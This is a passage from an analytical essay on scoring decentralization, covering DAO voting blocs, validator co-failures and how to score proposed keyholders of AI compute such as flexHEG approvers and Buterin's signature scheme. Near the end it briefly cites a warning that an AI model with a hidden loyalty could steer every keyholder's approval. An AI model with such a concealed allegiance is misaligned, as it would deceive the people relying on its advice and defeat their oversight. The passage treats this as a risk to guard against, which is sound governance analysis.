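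The paper uses the definition to prove how several practices affect decentralization. Splitting tokens between accounts doesn't change the score, because the accounts have the same owner and so the same interests. Bribery lowers the score, because the people who accept bribes join the briber's bloc. Bundling several proposals into one vote also tends to lower it, because members who disagree about the details may still vote the same way on the package. Secret ballots can raise it if members had been following influential colleagues to protect their reputations.

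Members who never vote have little interest in any outcome, so the method puts them all in one bloc, which Fábrega and colleagues call the "inactivity whale". If these members delegate their votes to several people with different views, the bloc breaks up and the score rises. A Nakamoto coefficient based on who casts the votes could fall, however, because a few delegates would have most of the votes.

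Treating non-voters as a bloc is questionable when the aim is to find who controls a DAO, since people who don't vote can't pass anything. But their absence gives others more power. In an example from Fábrega and colleagues, half of the tokens go unused and the small voters favour a proposal by two to one, yet large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can defeat it.

Nobody can observe members' interests directly, so Fábrega and colleagues estimate them from voting records. They studied 34 DAOs, taking ten proposals at a time, and sorted members with K-means, which divides records into a chosen number of groups so that each record is close to its group's average. They chose three groups to match the options of yes, no and abstain.

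| DAO | Average voting-bloc entropy | Approximate share of largest bloc | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.99 | 50% | 20 |
| Arbitrum | 0.93 | 53% | 24 |
| Uniswap | 0.74 | 60% | 28 |
| Aave | 0.54 | 69% | 9 |

In each case, counting individual holders suggests that control takes 9 to 28 parties, while grouping them by voting record produces one bloc with about half the tokens or more. Part of this gap comes from the choice of three groups. The largest of the three must have at least a third of the tokens, so the effective number can't exceed 3 even if thousands of members vote independently. Ten votes with three options each allow 59,049 different records, and the method sorts them all into three groups. The largest bloc may also consist mainly of people who didn't vote. Fábrega and colleagues caution against using the scores to compare DAOs directly, and suggest using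 them to follow one DAO over time.

Fábrega and colleagues tested the measure on Uniswap, which holds a preliminary vote to build agreement on a proposal before the binding one. As they expected, the average score fell, from 0.78 in preliminary votes to 0.66 in binding ones. A measure based only on token balances would have shown no change. This is evidence that the measure detects agreement, but the agreement may only reflect that the preliminary vote improved the proposals or removed unpopular ones. Some proposals, such as security fixes, attract nearly everyone's support, and they suggest giving these less weight or leaving them out.

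An earlier version of the work, *DAO Decentralization* (2023), also allows a score based on the distance between each pair of members, without grouping them into blocs. This avoids having to choose the number of groups, but an average over pairs can again hide a controlling bloc.

### Estimating links from behaviour

Choosing which votes to include can change the result as much as choosing the groups. The mathematician Lawrence Sirovich used information theory to estimate how many independent judges would behave like the nine on the US Supreme Court. According to The Washington Post's *Supreme Court Independence, by the Numbers*, he analysed 468 opinions from 1994 to 2002 and got 4.68. Leaving out the unanimous decisions, 47% of the total, raised the figure to 6.2. Unanimity might mean that the judges think alike or only that the cases were easy, and it's impossible to tell which from the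 votes alone.

Sirovich's measure also gives a different answer from Leinster and Cobbold's when there are two blocs. According to Science News, he said that a court strictly divided between liberals and conservatives would behave as if it had one judge, because the larger faction would decide every case. If the factions had five and four members, the order-2 number would be 81/41, or about 2. Sirovich's answer is more useful for identifying who controls the court's decisions, while the order-2 number is more useful for counting the separate views on the court.

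Holders can also agree either because one follows another or because they hold the same beliefs. *Valence and interactions in judicial voting* fits a model to Supreme Court votes and finds strong evidence both for judges' individual leanings and for interactions between them. If one holder follows another, an attacker who captures the leader gains both votes, whereas bribing one of two holders who only share beliefs need not affect the other.

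Missed votes are another kind of behaviour to study, because blockchains record every one. In *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, Vitalik Buterin (2024) tested whether validators with the same operator tend to fail together. He combined these records with public lists of the validators in known groups, such as Lido and Coinbase. He then counted co-failures, in which two validators from the same group were due to vote in the same slot (the period for one block) and both failed.

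Some co-failures would happen by chance, and estimating how many is the hard part. One of Buterin's methods multiplies the square of the network-wide failure rate by the number of pairs in each group. This does not account for some operators being less reliable than others, or for slots in which a late block makes many unrelated validators miss their votes. A better method replaces each member of a group with a random validator that has a similar failure rate, then counts the co-failures in these artificial groups.

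For brief failures, in which a validator had voted correctly the previous time, the real groups had 14.9 million co-failures and the artificial ones 8.4 million, a ratio of 1.8. For longer failures, the ratio was only 1.07. Estimating chance co-failures by squaring the network's failure rate would make brief co-failures look more than 16 times as common as chance predicts. The evidence for correlation is strong under every method, but the estimated size of the correlation depends heavily on the comparison.

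Buterin proposed using such correlations to set penalties, so that a validator would lose more for a missed vote when unusually many others miss theirs in the same slot. In his simulation, this reduced the advantage of large operators over small ones from about 1.4 times to 1.3 times. *EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024), which Buterin co-authored, turned the idea into a formal proposal, but it is still a draft.

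The analysis started from groups that were already known. Inferring secret groups from validators that fail together would be much harder, because a million validators form about 500 billion pairs, many of which would fail together by chance. Co-failures are also better evidence of shared equipment than of shared control. Buterin considers the objection that staking pools could avoid the penalties by separating their machines while keeping control in one place. He replies that this would at least raise their costs, and that political decentralization seems "very hard or impossible" to reward within the protocol.

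If a pool separates its machines, its validators might almost never fail together, yet one person could still decide how they all vote. Rivals who rent servers from the same company might often fail together without ever cooperating. A similarity table based on joint failures would therefore help predict outages but could be badly wrong about collusion.

### Why routine records may miss rare events

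Bribery, coercion and collusion are rare, so they may barely show up in ordinary data even when they are the main danger. Suppose each of nine keyholders is independently unavailable on 1% of days, and on one day in 10,000 a government orders all nine to stop. The order adds only about 0.01 to the correlation between any two of them, so their effective number is still about 8.3.

A 5-of-9 rule is blocked when five keyholders are unavailable, which would happen by coincidence on about one day in 80 million. The government's order is roughly 8,000 times as likely to cause this, although it hardly changes the effective number. A year of daily records would also have a 96% chance of containing no such order, and an analyst would then have no reason to suspect a link between the keyholders.

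More data would help if the rare event had the same cause as the routine failures, as when a host that has many short faults eventually has a long one. It would help much less if the causes differed. For example, Ronin's forgotten permission to sign for Axie DAO need not have made the two organisations' validators fail together before an attacker used it.

People who plan to collude can also hide it. They can vote against each other on minor matters, keep their machines apart and act together only when the prize is large enough. Their records might then look more independent than those of honest holders who happen to agree. A future bribe is even harder to detect, because the holders who will accept it may not yet be linked in any way.

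A high correlation between keyholders' past votes is a good reason to investigate a group, but a low one is weak evidence that its members are independent. For an m-of-n rule, it is better to calculate the Nakamoto coefficient both with and without a suspected link. If five of nine keyholders share a funder, the coefficient under a 5-of-9 rule is 5 when they are counted separately and 1 when they are counted as a single holder. An estimate of how likely the funder is to gain all five approvals is more useful than an average similarity, and it probably has to draw on the keyholders' contracts, finances and legal duties as well as their past votes.

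## How could the keyholders of AI compute be scored?

Nobody yet holds joint keys to the world's AI chips, so only proposed sets of keyholders can be scored. Several proposals specify who would hold the keys and how many holders would have to agree.

### Proposals for joint control

The simplest proposal, from Vitalik Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), is to put a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware so that the hardware keeps running only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military affiliation, all sign once a week. Each signature would apply to every device, so the bodies could not stop one country's machines and leave another's running. If AI began to look catastrophically dangerous, withholding signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Buterin would want this only if liability rules were not enough, and he calls both measures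 stopgaps, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

The most detailed hardware design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data going in and out. This processor could enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run or a requirement that several states approve the run. The power to change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

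A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes how that quorum might work. A few major states or blocs would act as approvers, and all of them would have to sign any new version of the rules. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, and chips without a current version would lock down. A smaller fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, could extend the existing version, so that no single approver could lock down everyone's chips by refusing to sign a new one.

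The draft treaty in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) would ban the largest training runs and require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve any others above a lower threshold. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that nine founding countries jointly build AI that could do nearly all economically useful work. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and two thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. The leaders of all nine would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres.

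The table shows the counts by name for each action. It assumes that there are three flexHEG approvers and that any founder could use a kill switch alone.

| Action | Who has to agree | Needed to act | Needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chips running (Buterin) | Three of three bodies | 3 | 1 |
| Change flexHEG rules | Every approver | 3 | 1 |
| Extend existing flexHEG rules | A majority of approvers | 2 | 2 |
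| Start a monitored training run (MIRI) | Inspectors from two countries | 2 | 1 |
| Decrypt model weights (Forethought) | Six of nine founders | 6 | 4 |
| Keep data centres running (Forethought) | All nine founders, by leaving the switches alone | 9 | 1 |

Joint approval could also restrain people inside one company or government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a small group could seize power with advanced AI, suggests requiring permission from multiple parties for access to models without safeguards. It also suggests that orders to military AI systems could require approval from several senior officials, but does not specify how many.

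None of these schemes is in operation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs conceptual and says they need significant research and development. An undated forum post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, reports no active flexHEG projects, though it mentions two startups working on tamper protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds such controls feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Forethought's plan for a joint project is a work in progress that its author doesn't currently intend to pursue.

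Nobody seems to have applied the Nakamoto coefficient or an effective number to the keyholders of AI compute either. The closest precedent is the Internet Computer, a blockchain that divides its work among small groups of machines with known owners. In *Advancing Blockchain Scalability*, Assmann and Burri (2024) calculate a separate coefficient for each characteristic of a group's machines, such as owner, data centre or country. The Internet Computer's community has adopted their method for deciding which machines to add.

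### How keyholders differ from miners and validators

The keyholders of AI compute would be few, publicly named and usually equal in power. Counting them by name therefore only restates the rule for how many of them must agree. The Nakamoto coefficient and similar measures add information only when someone groups the keyholders by what they depend on.

The difficulty with the data is also different, because the keyholders' names and the number of keys are known, but the relationships between the keyholders may not be. The organisers can at least demand disclosure. The Internet Computer, for instance, requires machine owners to provide proof of identity and a signed-off public record of where their machines are, and others can check the claimed location by timing how long messages take to arrive.

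Keyholders would also have more power over chip owners than mining pools have over miners, because miners can leave a pool they distrust, but the owner of a locked chip can't choose other keyholders.

A count suits this kind of control better than an index of overall concentration. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) draws this conclusion for votes on blockchain proposals, which either reach a quorum or do not. It also warns that the result depends heavily on what one includes. In Uniswap, where a quorum is 4% of all tokens, the two largest balances belong to addresses that cannot vote. Unusable keys cause a similar problem. If one member of a 6-of-9 set loses its key, three of the others can block an action, instead of the usual four.

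### Separate scores for misuse and obstruction

Keyholders need two scores. The misuse score is the smallest number of causes, such as a host or a government, that could produce enough approvals for a harmful action. The obstruction score is the smallest number that could block a legitimate action.

Averaging the two scores would be useless. With nine independent keyholders, the average is 5 under every rule from 1-of-9 to 9-of-9.

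Which score matters more depends on what happens when the keyholders do nothing. Optimism, for example, is a rollup, a blockchain that processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum. It has a security council of 13 keyholders, which can intervene in emergencies if ten of them agree. *Stages update*, by L2BEAT, a group that rates rollups, describes how the foundation behind Optimism could have stolen coins under a design introduced in June 2024. The foundation could have bribed four council members to do nothing, submitted a false record and waited seven days for it to take effect. The council's job was to stop false records, so four refusals were enough for misuse. Requiring all 13 members to agree would have made the theft easier, since one bribe would have been enough.

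Buterin's chips have the opposite default and stop unless all three bodies sign. One body can therefore impose a pause, and an attacker would have to capture all three to override it. If the chips instead ran until all three bodies ordered a stop, an attacker could keep a dangerous system running by capturing just one.

A stop-by-default system can also stop the chips by accident. Suppose each of the three bodies independently misses its signature in one week out of 1,000. All the chips would stop at least once in about 14% of years. If two signatures were enough, an accidental stop would happen about once in 6,400 years, but an attacker could override a pause by capturing two bodies instead of three.

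Deliberate obstruction could be worse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a state that secretly finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips. That state could refuse to sign any update, which would lock down its rivals' chips while its own kept working. Under Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures, refusing normally hurts everyone, including the country that refuses, but the secret bypass would protect this state.

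Different actions can have different thresholds. Scroll, another rollup, let a small group pause its blockchain indefinitely, but at first only a large majority of its council could lift the pause. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* explains that a blocking minority could have kept the system frozen. Scroll responded by giving a minority of the council the power to restart it.

Letting a majority of flexHEG approvers extend the old rules protects against obstruction in a similar way. But if an extension requires too few signatures, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Extending the rules therefore needs its own misuse score.

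### Nine keyholders under several governments

A state might appoint several keyholders and call them independent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that states will have an incentive to make their representatives vote as a bloc, so it makes sense to count keyholders by government as well as individually.

Suppose a 6-of-9 rule has six keyholders under one government and one under each of three others. Six keyholders are needed to act and four to block, but the government with six can do either alone. The squares of the governments' shares of keyholders add up to (36 + 1 + 1 + 1)/81, so the order-2 effective number of governments is 81/39, or about 2.1.

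If only three keyholders are under the first government and the other six are under six different ones, acting takes four governments (the first and three others) and blocking takes two. The effective number rises to 81/15, or 5.4.

The table compares these two arrangements with some others, all under the same 6-of-9 rule.

| Keys per government | Governments needed to act | Governments needed to block | Effective number |
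|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 5.4 |
| One each | 6 | 4 | 9.0 |

As with blockchains, the effective number can mislead. It is 3.9 when one government holds four keys and five others hold one each, but only 3.0 when three governments hold three keys each. Yet the government with four keys can block everything on its own, which no government can do when each holds three.

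Politics may push the obstruction score down to 1. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that major states would probably insist on enough votes to block new rules alone, because other states could otherwise combine against them. The paper puts this number at *n* − *k* under a *k*-of-*n* rule, but blocking actually takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes. Under 6-of-9, each such state would therefore want four keys. If two rival powers both got them, the result would be the 4, 4, 1 arrangement, in which each has a veto and neither can act without the other. The rivals may accept only this kind of agreement, and it protects well against misuse by either one.

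Forethought's nine founding countries would each hold one part of the model weights, so the scores by government are 6 to decrypt the weights and 4 to prevent decryption. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. If these five acted as a bloc, they could prevent decryption on their own and would need only one more country to decrypt the weights.

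Other decisions in the same plan have quite different scores. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could also block these alone, because the other countries could not reach two thirds of the votes without it. The misuse score of 6 for the encrypted weights is therefore a poor measure of who would run the project.

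### Adding employers, funders and equipment

Keyholders can share an employer, funder or supplier as well as a government. The next table takes the arrangement with three keyholders under one government and six under six others, and adds hypothetical links. Each row assumes that the government, employer, funder or supplier could dictate or withhold the approvals of everyone who depends on it.

| Links considered | Fewest causes to act | Fewest causes to block |
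|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 |
| Two keyholders have the same employer | 5 | 3 |
| Three are under one government | 4 | 2 |
| Three of the other six have the same funder | 4 | 2 |
| The shared government and the shared funder together | 2 | 2 |
| Five use one maker's signing devices and four use another's | 2 | 1 |
| One firm can change the firmware on every chip | 1 | 1 |

Counting by government alone or by funder alone gives a misuse score of 4, but misses that the shared government controls three keys and the funder controls three different ones, which together make the six needed to act. The lowest scores in the table are 1 for misuse and 1 for blocking, because of the firmware. If the organisers fixed that problem, the misuse score would rise to 2, but the blocking score would stay at 1 until they spread the signing devices among more makers, because one supplier could still block.

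The assumption that a funder completely controls a keyholder is too strong for some links, so the analyst should again calculate the scores with and without the funder. A keyholder with savings or a fixed contract may refuse to obey. Financial pressure also takes time to work, so it matters less for an urgent decision than for a yearly review of the rules.

A convenient way to require several approvals is to store the complete signing key in a single secure device that signs only after enough keyholders have approved. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) points out that an attacker who gains use of that key can bypass the keyholders. The misuse score is then 1, however many approvals the device is supposed to check. Having each AI chip verify the keyholders' separate signatures would avoid this weakness.

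Keyholders might also rely on the same AI model to check what they are signing. Using models from several developers might not help much, because AI judges make correlated errors. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that someone could build a model with a hidden loyalty. If all nine keyholders accepted such a model's advice without another check, it could obtain every approval.

The list of causes should also include the power to appoint and dismiss keyholders. Scroll's security council had 12 members, nine of whom had to approve its actions. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) describes the members as highly technical and independent, yet Scroll's team decided on its own to dissolve the council. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. If a president could replace all nine keyholders in a week, their independence would protect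 against misuse for only about that long.

### Why control of firmware can override the keyholders

Firmware is the built-in program that tells a chip how to check the keyholders' signatures. A firm that could change the firmware without the keyholders' consent could make the chip skip the check, accept the firm's own signature, or lock down. The firm could then act or block action on its own, so the keyholders' scores would be irrelevant. A government that could give orders to the firm would have the same power.

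This problem is more serious than a dominant client on a blockchain, because blockchain users can refuse an update. A flexHEG chip might stop working if its owner did not install an update every few months, so anyone who could issue updates alone would control every chip that depended on them.

The flexHEG proposal addresses this by requiring the approvers to sign each firmware update. Their public keys, which the chip uses to verify their signatures, would go into the device during assembly. Petrie and colleagues also want the design to be open source and the supply chain monitored to the satisfaction of everyone involved. These measures would take control of updates away from the manufacturer, but a dishonest factory might still install an extra key or a hidden flaw, so inspectors would have to examine the chips as well as the published code.

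A useful firmware score should also include how much computing power an attacker could release. Buterin's minimum target is a 90% cut in available compute. A single firm whose chips provided more than 10% of the world's AI compute could defeat that target by leaving its own chips running. Chips without the mechanism, such as older ones, could also defeat it. A state with its own chip industry would not need to capture any keyholders to escape the restrictions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that such a state could gradually leave an agreement by making chips without them.

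### A minimum rule instead of a score

L2BEAT already applies a simple test to security councils. To reach Stage 1 in its ratings, a rollup with such a council must meet three conditions, which Base's *Security Council* lists:

- The group has at least eight members.
- At least 75% of them must approve an action.
- Enough members come from outside the rollup's main operator to block an action.

On a council of eight, six members must approve an action and three can block it, so at least three must be outsiders. The operator can then have at most five members, one too few to act alone. The same holds for a council of any size, because if the outsiders can block an action, there are too few insiders to approve it alone.

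With nine keyholders, the 75% condition would require a 7-of-9 rule. Suppose one government again has six keys and three other governments have one each. If the first government is treated as the operator, the set passes the test. That government now needs a key from one other government to act, which raises the misuse score by government from 1 to 2. But it can still block everything alone, so the obstruction score remains 1. L2BEAT's third condition protects against misuse by one named insider but does not prevent that insider from stopping the system.

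The outsiders may also have links to one another. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025) points out that council members could collude, or be coerced or hacked in the same way. It calls the requirement for outsiders a "far from perfect" remedy.

A limit on shared dependencies would cover more of these cases. Assmann and Burri's "shard limit" caps how many machines in a group can share an owner, country or other characteristic. If no cause can affect more than *L* keyholders, then *k* causes can affect at most *k* × *L*, even if one is a government and another is a funder. For a 6-of-9 rule, this guarantees minimum scores without a search for the smallest set of causes.

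| Most keyholders any one cause can affect | Minimum misuse score | Minimum obstruction score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

A limit of three already prevents any single listed cause from triggering an action or blocking one. A limit of two would be safer against misuse but harder to meet, because nine keyholders would need signing devices from at least five independent makers. Neither limit protects against faulty firmware, which affects the chips rather than the keyholders.

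A limit is easier to enforce than a score because everyone knows in advance whether a set of keyholders will pass. A score also shows how far a passing set exceeds the limit, for example when its count is 4 and the required minimum is 2. It is probably most practical to require a limit and publish the scores too.

Experience with security councils suggests that how members are chosen matters as much as either. *Security Councils in Practice* reports that the team behind Taiko, a rollup with a 7-of-9 rule for emergencies, picked all of its council's members, who include Taiko employees. Holders of Arbitrum's token elect the members of its 9-of-12 council for one-year terms, and the rollup's operator cannot count on any of them to sign automatically. Counting each named member separately would make the two councils look broadly similar.

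### Objections to scoring keyholders

A published score gives designers a reason to improve the score instead of the system, but Arbitrum shows that pursuing a score can also improve the system. Arbitrum once had two councils with the same 12 members. One needed nine approvals to act immediately, and the other needed seven to act after a delay. In theory, the first could stop a harmful decision by the second. But according to a discussion on Goverland, once seven members agreed, the remaining five were too few to stop them, so the real threshold was seven. After L2BEAT tightened its requirements, Arbitrum's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) proposed changing the structure to keep its Stage 1 rating. Token holders approved the change almost unanimously, and both councils now need nine approvals.

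Designers can also put pressure on the people who set the standard. When L2BEAT proposed that a rollup's safeguards should still work if its council became permanently inactive, a post on Starknet's forum, *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, argued that this test belonged in a higher stage. The argument may be right, but a rollup has an interest in keeping its rating. AI compute keyholders would have stronger political backing than a rollup, so the scorers should be independent of whoever appoints the keyholders. It would also help to score several kinds of dependency, because organisers could easily find nine people with different passports, but it would be harder to find nine who also had different employers, funders and equipment.

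A more serious objection is that the most dangerous links between keyholders are secret. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* observes that identity checks confirm who the members are but cannot show whether they act for someone else. On the Internet Computer, reviewers have sometimes overruled the official figures for this reason. Lorimer (*Adjusting Target Topology for Caffeine Scaling*) opposed a group of 13 machines with 13 different providers because two of the providers belonged to a cluster he did not consider independent. In another vote, aligatorr (*Subnet Management*) supported a change that lowered the Nakamoto coefficient, citing concerns about collusion between providers.

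A low score is a reliable warning even if some links are hidden. Keyholders could also be required to declare their contracts, funding and equipment, with penalties for omissions. These declarations would not reveal an intelligence agency's informant, and publishing them in full would help attackers choose targets. Independent auditors could examine the full records and publish only the scores and the reasons for them.

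Some keyholders are also harder to coerce than others. A judge with a lifetime appointment may be able to resist a government that could quickly dismiss a civil servant. If all three keyholders under the largest government were as secure as the judge, counting them separately might be more accurate. The misuse score for the second arrangement would then be between 4 and 6.

More precise estimates would be largely guesswork, but there are so few keyholders that analysts can examine every minimal combination, meaning one with no unnecessary members. In the second arrangement, 21 minimal combinations of governments can act and 21 can block. Six of the blocking combinations pair the largest government with one other. Analysts could start by asking how likely the two governments in each of these pairs are to cooperate.

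The same keyholder may also be easier to pressure into obstruction than into misuse. L2BEAT notes that everyone can see an Arbitrum council member's vote, but a member who doesn't vote could be objecting or just unavailable. A frightened keyholder can therefore stay silent without explaining why, whereas approving a harmful action leaves a signature.

Finally, keyholders who are normally independent may not remain so in a crisis. If war broke out and three of the six smaller governments in the second arrangement joined an alliance led by the largest one, the alliance would have six keys and both scores would fall to 1. Even with only one ally, the largest government could block. Analysts should therefore recalculate the scores for specific crises, such as a war between major powers or a sudden claim that one country is about to gain an overwhelming lead in AI.

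L2BEAT warns that urgency makes it harder for council members to examine a request, so an attacker could manufacture an emergency to get a malicious one approved. Members of Arbitrum's council usually take at least 24 hours to act because they check proposals carefully. A rule that required an answer within an hour would save time by cutting out most of that checking.

L2BEAT's remedy is to separate a quick, temporary pause from permanent changes. In Optimism, the foundation can pause the blockchain immediately, but the pause expires after six months and the foundation cannot repeat it without the council's approval. The council can also end the pause early. AI compute could similarly require few approvals for a short emergency stop and many more for changing the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests another safeguard, which is to always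 allow small computations even if the approvers cannot agree, though it expects this to be very difficult to build into early devices. A captured group could still cause a stoppage under either arrangement, but it would have less power to make the damage permanent.
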